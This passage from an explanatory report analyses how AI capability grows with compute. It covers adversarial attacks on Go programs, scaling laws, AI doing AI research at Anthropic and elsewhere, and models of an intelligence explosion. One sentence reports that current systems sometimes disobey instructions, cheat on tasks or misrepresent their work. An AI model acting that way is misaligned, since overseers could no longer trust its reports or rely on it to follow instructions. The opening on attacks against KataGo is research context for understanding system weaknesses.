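Each defence helped against attacks that were already known, but none stopped new ones. The third result ruled out one suspected cause, the type of network that most Go programs use. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

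In a race between AI systems, then, a large lead in average ability does not make the leader safe from a much weaker rival. But the attackers had the advantage that they could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked, and the network did not change while they trained against it. A developer that keeps its system private and updates it often would be harder to attack. It would still not be perfectly safe, since the attacker built for KataGo also won 6 percent of games against Leela Zero, another Go program, without any further training.

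### Beyond the board

These records show no sign that programs improve more slowly once they reach human ability. The trend line for chess passes Carlsen's rating without bending, and programs for Hex and Connect Four stop improving only when they approach perfect play, a limit set by the game itself. This is good evidence that capability keeps rising with computing power. The records also suggest that further gains require large increases in computing power, since a chess or Go program needs about ten times as much to beat its former self in four games out of five. Thompson and colleagues warn that such gains become hard to afford when chip prices stop falling quickly.

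However, games are unusually easy to learn because the rules never change, each game ends with a definite result, and AlphaGo Zero could practise at 0.4 seconds a move. Most work in business, politics or war offers no such practice. Ord thinks that even with unlimited computing, present methods might level off in fields where nobody has a clear way to score an answer.

Self-play also differs from recursive self-improvement because a program that gets better at Go does not get better at designing Go programs. Each version of AlphaGo Zero produced better practice games for the next, but it could not improve the training method. People invented that method, and a person found the fiftyfold reduction in computing.

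Chess and Go give mixed support to the claim that intelligence brings power. From equal starting positions, a player rated a few hundred Elo points higher wins nearly every game. But Go players can even out a match by giving the weaker side extra stones at the start, and Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. A state or company that starts with most of the world's factories, soldiers and money has a similar head start, and greater intelligence may not be enough to overcome it.

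## Language models: how capability grows with computing

Whether a language model's capability grows linearly with compute depends on which capability is measured. A model's error in predicting text falls far more slowly than its compute grows. Broad indices of ability have risen roughly with the logarithm of compute. But the length of the software tasks that models can finish has grown almost in proportion to compute, if better training methods count as extra compute.

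### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns by predicting text. It gives a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Researchers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

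In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A/N^a is the error that comes from having too few of them, with A = 406 and a = 0.34.
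- D is the number of tokens in the training text. B/D^b is the error that comes from having too little text, with B = 411 and b = 0.28.
- E, about 1.69, is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write.

Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations. If developers divide their compute, C, between parameters (N) and text (D) in the best way, the reducible loss, L − E, shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is C^(−0.154). Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154) times the compute, or about 90 times. Ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of it.

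Later work has corrected both papers. Kaplan's team had advised spending most extra compute on bigger models, but Hoffmann's team found that text should grow as fast as parameters. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song (2024) traced much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of small models and its decision to leave some parameters out of the count. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) then refitted the 2022 data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. These small changes greatly affect the cost of progress:

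| Scaling law | Exponent of compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.057 | about 190,000 times |
| 2022 | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| 2022, refitted in 2024 | 0.178 | about 50 times |

The first row is a rough comparison because the 2020 law had no floor E. It follows *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), which applies the 2020 exponent to the reducible loss. If error were inversely proportional to compute, doubling the compute would halve the error.

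### Why a small fall in error can matter a great deal

Gundlach and colleagues quote losses of 5.16 for a version of GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3, a fall of about 15 percent. The difference in practical ability was much larger. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, added two-digit numbers correctly essentially every time, while a version with 13 billion parameters did so about half the time.

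Such gains barely change the loss because it is an average over all text, and most text contains no sums. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 10 to 90 percent. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0022, about a tenth of one percent of a typical loss.

Test scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. They barely move at first, then climb quickly, then level off near the maximum. In the steep part of the curve, a small fall in loss raises scores a lot, and it raises them even more on long tasks that fail if any step fails.

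### Growth per year and growth per unit of compute

Single tests soon become too easy for new models, so Epoch AI combines scores from more than three dozen of them in its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Between them are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way gained 6 points a year.

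These are gains per year, and compute grew exponentially over the same years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an estimate equivalent to about 15 index points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The compute behind the largest models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, gives the same rate for recent years. Fivefold growth would by itself add about 10 points a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and compute grows exponentially, capability therefore rises in a straight line over time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord makes the same point about compute in general, and adds that exponential growth in inputs cannot continue forever.

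Better methods also raise the index. Gundlach and colleagues assume that these methods make compute 2.8 times as effective each year, which would add another 7 points. The total would be 17 points a year, more than the index has gained, so at least one of these figures is probably too high. The rate of progress in methods is especially uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but individual estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls its estimation method "quite unreliable".

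As with Elo ratings, growth with compute is logarithmic only on the index as published. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as e raised to the index, and on that scale capability grows as compute to the power 6.5.

METR's time horizon has more meaningful units. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a guess from January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

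The margin was so wide because the model could do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Ord notes that METR said this version could not measure horizons beyond 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

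A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. Effective compute has grown 14-fold a year, with a fivefold increase from more compute and a 2.8-fold increase from better methods, so the horizon has grown almost in proportion to it. This is the best argument for calling capability linear in effective compute, but it is only a correlation. Developers also changed how they trained and ran their models over the same period, and the 2.8-fold figure comes from older models.

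Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the task length AI could handle from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, a steady doubling time understates how much progress has sped up since models passed 30 minutes.

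### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Since 2024, developers have put more compute into reinforcement learning and thinking time, besides learning from text. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers. Thinking time is the amount of reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the gains from more thinking time and more reinforcement learning, using charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. On problems from an American school mathematics contest, 100 times as much thinking time raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The next model, o3, roughly fits this pattern. Its results and o1's together go from 26 to 88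 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because a long attempt at a problem yields little information beyond whether the answer was right. Predicting text, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every token. Ord estimates that it yields more than 10,000 times as much information per unit of compute.

The early gains nevertheless took little extra compute, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute by less than a tenth. By July 2025, xAI appeared to be using as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the initial training from text. Another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that point would multiply total training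 compute by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before such gains required too much compute.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points in charts with unnumbered axes. Better training methods can also steepen the curve, and in one study a newer method more than doubled the slope. The index kept rising after Ord wrote, so the slowdown had not shown up by summer 2026.

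Ord also worried that more thinking time only lets a model work longer, without making it more intelligent. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later gave evidence against this. It found that Astra's time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes even when the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The same researchers had forecast a horizon of only about 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to solving all their tasks, but the model evidently does much more per step than its predecessors.

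If a weaker model can solve a problem at all, its owner can often match a better model by paying for more reasoning. A weaker Hex program can likewise catch up by searching longer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold each year, so a result that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year. But there are some problems a weaker model can't solve however long it reasons, and a leader could profit from solving those first.

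### A $1,000 model against a growing budget

If each further gain costs so much, a large budget might eventually buy very little advantage. Gundlach and colleagues test this idea by modelling two developers who each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ calculations. The small developer keeps spending $1,000 on each later model, while the large developer multiplies its budget by about 3.6 each year.

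Both get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year from cheaper hardware, and 2.8 times as much out of that computing from better methods. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year and the large developer's 14-fold. By the 2022 scaling law, each model's loss above the floor is 1070 × C^(−0.155). Working through these assumptions gives:

| Year | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Large developer's loss above the floor | Gap |
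|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.035 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap opens because the large developer's loss falls faster at first. It is widest after a little over three years, then narrows. By then the large developer has little reducible loss left, while the small one still has plenty, which shared progress in hardware and methods keeps reducing. With the much lower 2020 exponent, the gap would take about ten years to peak.

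People who only use AI, rather than train it, catch up sooner. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of a given ability falls by a factor of nine each year, so a fixed budget is eventually enough to run the best model available. In real test scores, they found that the gap between cheap models and the best ones had been shrinking. When they compared models by size, as a proxy for training budget, the gap was constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive.

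The gap in loss between the two developers shrinks, but their models become equally useful only if the last small reductions in error don't matter much. The small developer's loss above the floor is seven times the large developer's in year 10 and nineteen times in year 15. If that loss shows up as mistakes, the large developer's system can work far longer without making one. The time lag also grows, and the small developer's year-10 model only matches the large developer's model from about year 5.

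Gundlach and colleagues raise several of these objections themselves. Small differences in loss may hide a large difference in a particular skill, such as arithmetic, and a slight edge can decide who wins a contest. When they modelled tasks that need several right answers in a row, the large developer's advantage lasted longer. They also warn that scores on a test with a maximum mark must eventually converge, even if the systems' abilities do not.

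The weakest assumption for self-improving AI is that both developers get better methods at the same rate. If the small developer got the cheaper hardware but none of the better methods, its loss above the floor in year 10 would be 0.50 instead of 0.10. It would be in roughly that position if the leader's AI discovered improvements that others could not copy.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a policy brief on the paper, concludes that restricting access to computing hardware may not keep powerful AI in a few hands, and that governments might also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. This fits the assumption about shared methods, because the small developer catches up only if the methods spread.

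### Where human examples run out

A model trained on human writing can learn more than any one person knows, because the writing has millions of authors and records many results that no reader could have guessed. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect that after 2028 the amount of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts can write extra examples, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for a system that is already better than they are.

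Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if a computer can check the answers. The model tries a task many times, and a program tests each attempt, for example by running the code or checking the proof line by line. Training then makes the reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely, and the model moves on to harder tasks. People need to know only how to recognise a solution, not how to find one. But the model must succeed occasionally. If it solves a task once in a hundred attempts, 500 attempts will give it about five successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, 500 attempts will almost certainly give it none.

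Mathematics is the clearest case of AI going beyond human examples, because in 2026 AI systems settled questions that had been open for decades. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. Terence Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

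In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that a central theory of the strong nuclear force is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues, 2026) accepted the proof but said that it had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. So the models still depend on what people have written, but human ability is evidently not a ceiling in mathematics. A few solved problems can't show how quickly ability rises with compute above the human level.

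### Fields without cheap checks

Outside mathematics and programming, the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures all rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, in which models have five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

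METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't establish a limit, since current models can do many things that models of a year ago could not.

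An unreliable check is a serious problem when correct answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is correct and a judge makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge approves 95 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about one in six approved attempts is correct, so training mostly rewards wrong answers that the judge has accepted. A program that checks proofs makes almost no such mistakes.

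Some checks are reliable but slow. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example of a field where progress may depend on costly, noisy experiments. If each experiment takes a month and each round depends on the last, a laboratory can complete only 120 rounds in ten years, however many experiments it runs side by side. Better thinking could still help researchers choose better experiments. Skills learned in mathematics may also carry over to other fields, though how far is still unclear.

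Because of this unevenness, a leading system might become far better than its rivals at attacking computers without gaining a similar advantage in persuading or governing people. Models can practise hacking millions of times on imitation networks because a break-in either works or fails, but they can't practise politics or war this way.

The shift away from human text may also make it harder for trailing developers to keep up. Nearly every developer could get text from the internet, but each has to pay for its own model's practice attempts and can keep them private. Rivals can still train on the outputs of any model on sale, though Epoch AI warns that models trained this way tend to be more brittle and to do better on tests than in real work.

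## AI that does AI research: when the feedback loop speeds up and what limits it

Unlike Go programs, language models might complete the loop Good described, because they can write code, run experiments and interpret the results. AI companies now give them a large part of this work.

### What AI does inside the companies

According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic has also published an estimate of how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level supervision from people. That share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. It is much lower than the share of code because research involves more than coding, and because people still direct and check much of the code that AI writes.

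Other companies describe their use of AI more loosely. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, including agents that run code to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI in almost all coding, technical design and development of research ideas, though how much depends on the task. Chan and colleagues quote these statements, which show how widely staff use AI but not how much of the research it does.

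Research also involves deciding what to investigate. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. On one problem in AI safety research, AI systems working by themselves found better solutions than people had.

One early system carried out a whole research project, from coming up with ideas and running the experiments to writing the paper. The paper passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main programme.

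Today's systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and they cannot complete some tasks at all, so people have to step in. A high score on a test doesn't guarantee that a model will make researchers more productive.

A feedback loop requires AI to get better at producing improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, warns that an agent can keep getting better at its tasks without getting better at producing improvements. The method that improves it may stay the same throughout, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

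### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI had sped up research at Anthropic. After studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, it estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic invited the review, and METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of AI companies' models.

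The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

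Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company reaches if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that it might soon reach this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

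Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from larger training runs. If each normally contributes half and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress in methods rises with the square root of labour when experimental compute is fixed. Tripling that progress then takes nine times the labour, or about four times with more cautious starting figures. Because the easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra's best guess for the multiple currently needed is about ten, as if every researcher had ten days of work for each calendar day. Anthropic's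 staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the compute that researchers use for experiments is a separate input. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. A company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would have good reason to buy them more compute, and once Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half.

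Tadepalli's objection matters for the feedback loop because AI can improve its own software, but someone has to buy more chips. A speed-up that depends on buying chips will last only as long as the money and the supply of chips last.

### The growth equation

Ord and Chan and colleagues both use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

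dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it does with a fixed amount of computing.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work.
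- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β equal to 1, for example, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. Human researchers can sustain the growth rate only if their number keeps rising.

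Now suppose that AI does all the research. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

With C held fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the scarcer ideas, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer.

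The same condition is often written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort doubles efficiency one and a half times. When AI does the research, this also doubles research labour one and a half times, which is more than the single doubling that started the loop. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent of A in dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ = β, but with λ = 1 and β = 2/3, Ord's exponent is 1.33 and λ/β is 1.5.

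The table shows how long software efficiency takes to double ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase, if the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | r = λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 210 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 26 months |

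In the last row, the tenth doubling takes about three weeks. The two rows with r = 1.5 differ because r determines whether growth speeds up, while λ − β determines how quickly.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked whether a mind that reinvested its gains in itself would fizzle, combust or explode. These outcomes correspond roughly to r below 1, equal to 1 and above 1. He had argued in 2008 that only a very exact law of diminishing returns would produce a comfortable pace. The equation only partly supports this claim. Growth is perfectly steady only when r is exactly 1, but the explosion is very mild when r is slightly above 1. If λ exceeds β by 0.05, ten doublings take 52 months instead of 60.

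If A is efficiency, the equation also leaves out gains in intelligence, because the loop produces more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as a minimum, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Chan and colleagues note that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, in which case a gain in ability would be worth more than the equation implies.

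There could be millions of AI systems doing research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models wrote about 500,000 tokens per attempt, with each attempt lasting up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per attempt gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and that the company used all of its computing power for research.

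### What is the value of r?

The most direct estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in three areas of AI research. It measured research effort by counting the different people who had published papers in each area. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies entirely above 1.

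Chan and colleagues average the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, then after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as it is now. This assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else slows progress.

The value of λ looks too high. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and progress would gradually slow. The estimate of r therefore depends heavily on λ, which is uncertain. This doesn't prove that r is below 1, because a new fit with λ limited to 1 might also lower β, which would raise r.

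One likely reason for the high figure is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. Some software improvements depend on growing compute. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only in large training runs. An estimate that credits researchers with such gains will be too high for a loop in which compute stays fixed.

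Most estimates of r could also err in the opposite direction, because they count only improvements to a model's initial training and omit later training and better tools. The count of authors could make r too high or too low if it leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped and whose number grew at a different rate. Economists have tested these equations mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether they still hold when the research workforce grows a hundredfold.

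Computer chips show that r can be above 1 even in a field where ideas get much harder to find. Thorstad cites an eighteen-fold rise in chip research, which is about four doublings of effort. Over the same period, transistor counts doubled more than twenty times, which gives an r of about 5. This overstates r for chips because the research figure is based on spending, which covers equipment as well as people. Still, the example shows that rising research costs do not by themselves rule out an explosion.

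### Why Ord thinks infinity is unlikely

In the example with λ = 1 and β = 2/3, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an unlimited number of them would take 29 months, at which point A would be infinite. People who use such models generally assume that the models stop matching reality before then. Ord shows that the infinity also depends on treating improvement as continuous.

In reality, a system has to finish one improvement before using it to make the next. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. If every round takes three months, there are forty rounds in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end, however large the steps have become. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

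For A to become infinite by a particular date, two conditions must hold:

- The generation times of infinitely many rounds must add up to a finite total.
- A must grow without limit as the rounds continue.

Ord proves that together these conditions are also sufficient. If the rounds take one year, half a year, a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and A becomes infinite by then even if each round adds only the same small amount. If they take one year, half a year, a third and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite. A then remains finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it enormously.

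The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the first kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until the speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone could shrink generation times in this way without limit. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and a better initial training run takes months. Changing the software that gives a model its tools and instructions can take seconds, but a loop that changed only this would soon run out of improvements. Ord therefore expects four phases:

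1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling. Whether every system would reach the same ceiling is part of Yampolskiy's theory.

Ruling out infinitely fast progress is not very reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, the world would still get what used to be ten years of progress every year.

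Ord also warns that a few months of measurements cannot show where the process will lead. Capability that grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third would be speeding up, but it would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describes a slower case in a post about chess and computing, in which a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. The machine would improve itself for ever, but its intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. CITP considers it plausible that machine design has returns of this kind.

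### Compute for experiments

Chan and colleagues list four frictions. The first is the scarcity of ideas, which the equation already includes. The second is the supply of computing power and data. An AI company with 20 million artificial researchers would not have 20 million times as much hardware to test their ideas on.

In Tadepalli's formula, if the compute for experiments is fixed, progress depends on labour to the power 0.55, so λ is 0.55. In the example where β is 2/3, r would then fall from 1.5 to about 0.8, and growth would slow down instead of speeding up.

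Choosing better experiments is one way around the compute limit. If an AI researcher chose them well enough to get as much from its compute as a human expert would from twice the amount, it would make about 37 percent more progress, according to Tadepalli's formula. Better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can try ideas on small models before using them on large ones. Performance follows regular curves from small training runs to larger ones, both in Jones's networks for Hex and in the scaling laws for language models.

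But the escape fails if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. In that case, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, according to a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu that Chan and colleagues cite. More efficient software would not help by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for large training runs by the same proportion. Small experiments would have missed the main benefit of the transformer, for example. Nobody has published enough data to show how common such methods are, so this seems the most serious of the frictions.

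A shortage of data may be less of a problem in AI research than in other fields. An agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the resulting model is better, so it does not need a human example to copy.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The tasks AI cannot do limit how much it can speed up research. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, research would be ten times as fast. With AI doing 99 percent, the limit rises to 100 times. At 26 percent, the share AI completed at Anthropic in August, it is 1.35 times.

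This makes Cotra's tenfold estimate look high. Even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, it would have to make people about seven times as fast at the rest to reach tenfold. That is possible, because AI also helps with work it can't finish alone, and the 26 percent share has probably risen since August. But the public evidence for a gain of that size is largely informal reports from staff.

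The limit rises faster as AI learns to do more of the work. Going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by as much as going from zero to 90. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the recent growth in the length of tasks that models can finish, and calculate that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. They also cite a theoretical study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which automation that advances fast enough in both software and hardware can cause an explosion even though some tasks remain difficult.

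The weakness of both arguments is that nobody knows which tasks will be automated last. If inventing new training methods were one of them, no amount of automated coding would make up for it. GPT-6 still fails at some of OpenAI's own debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, grants in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

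### Training runs that take months

Some work takes a long time no matter how many researchers work on it. A large training run can last three months or more, and a developer doesn't get the full benefit of a better method until a model trained with it is finished.

In the example with r = 1.5, the first four doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months. If nothing limits how short a doubling can be, the remaining six take less than nine months in total. If each doubling needs a new three-month training run, those six take 18 months, and all ten take about 36 months instead of 26. As in Ord's third phase, growth is then steady, at one doubling every three months, which is still twice as fast as at the start.

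A minimum training time for each new model does not limit how much better that model can be than the last. If AI researchers used a three-month training run to find enough improvements to make the next model four times as good, ability would double twice per run. Developers can also improve a finished model repeatedly with further training, which takes less time than training a new one. And runs can get shorter if better methods achieve the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far any of this can go. A delay of months therefore seems more likely to slow an intelligence explosion than to prevent one.

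### Naam's case against an explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop is currently much too weak to run away. He estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

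Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can do only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI's ability speeds up research by less than the one before. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. When Naam wrote in September, there was no sign that progress had sped up.

METR's report appeared six weeks later and is the main evidence against the last point, but it is not decisive because the low end of METR's range is a speed-up of only 10 percent. The faster progress that Epoch AI found came with reasoning models, so it may have had little to do with AI doing research. There now seems to be some sign of acceleration, but how much of it comes from the feedback loop is still in doubt.

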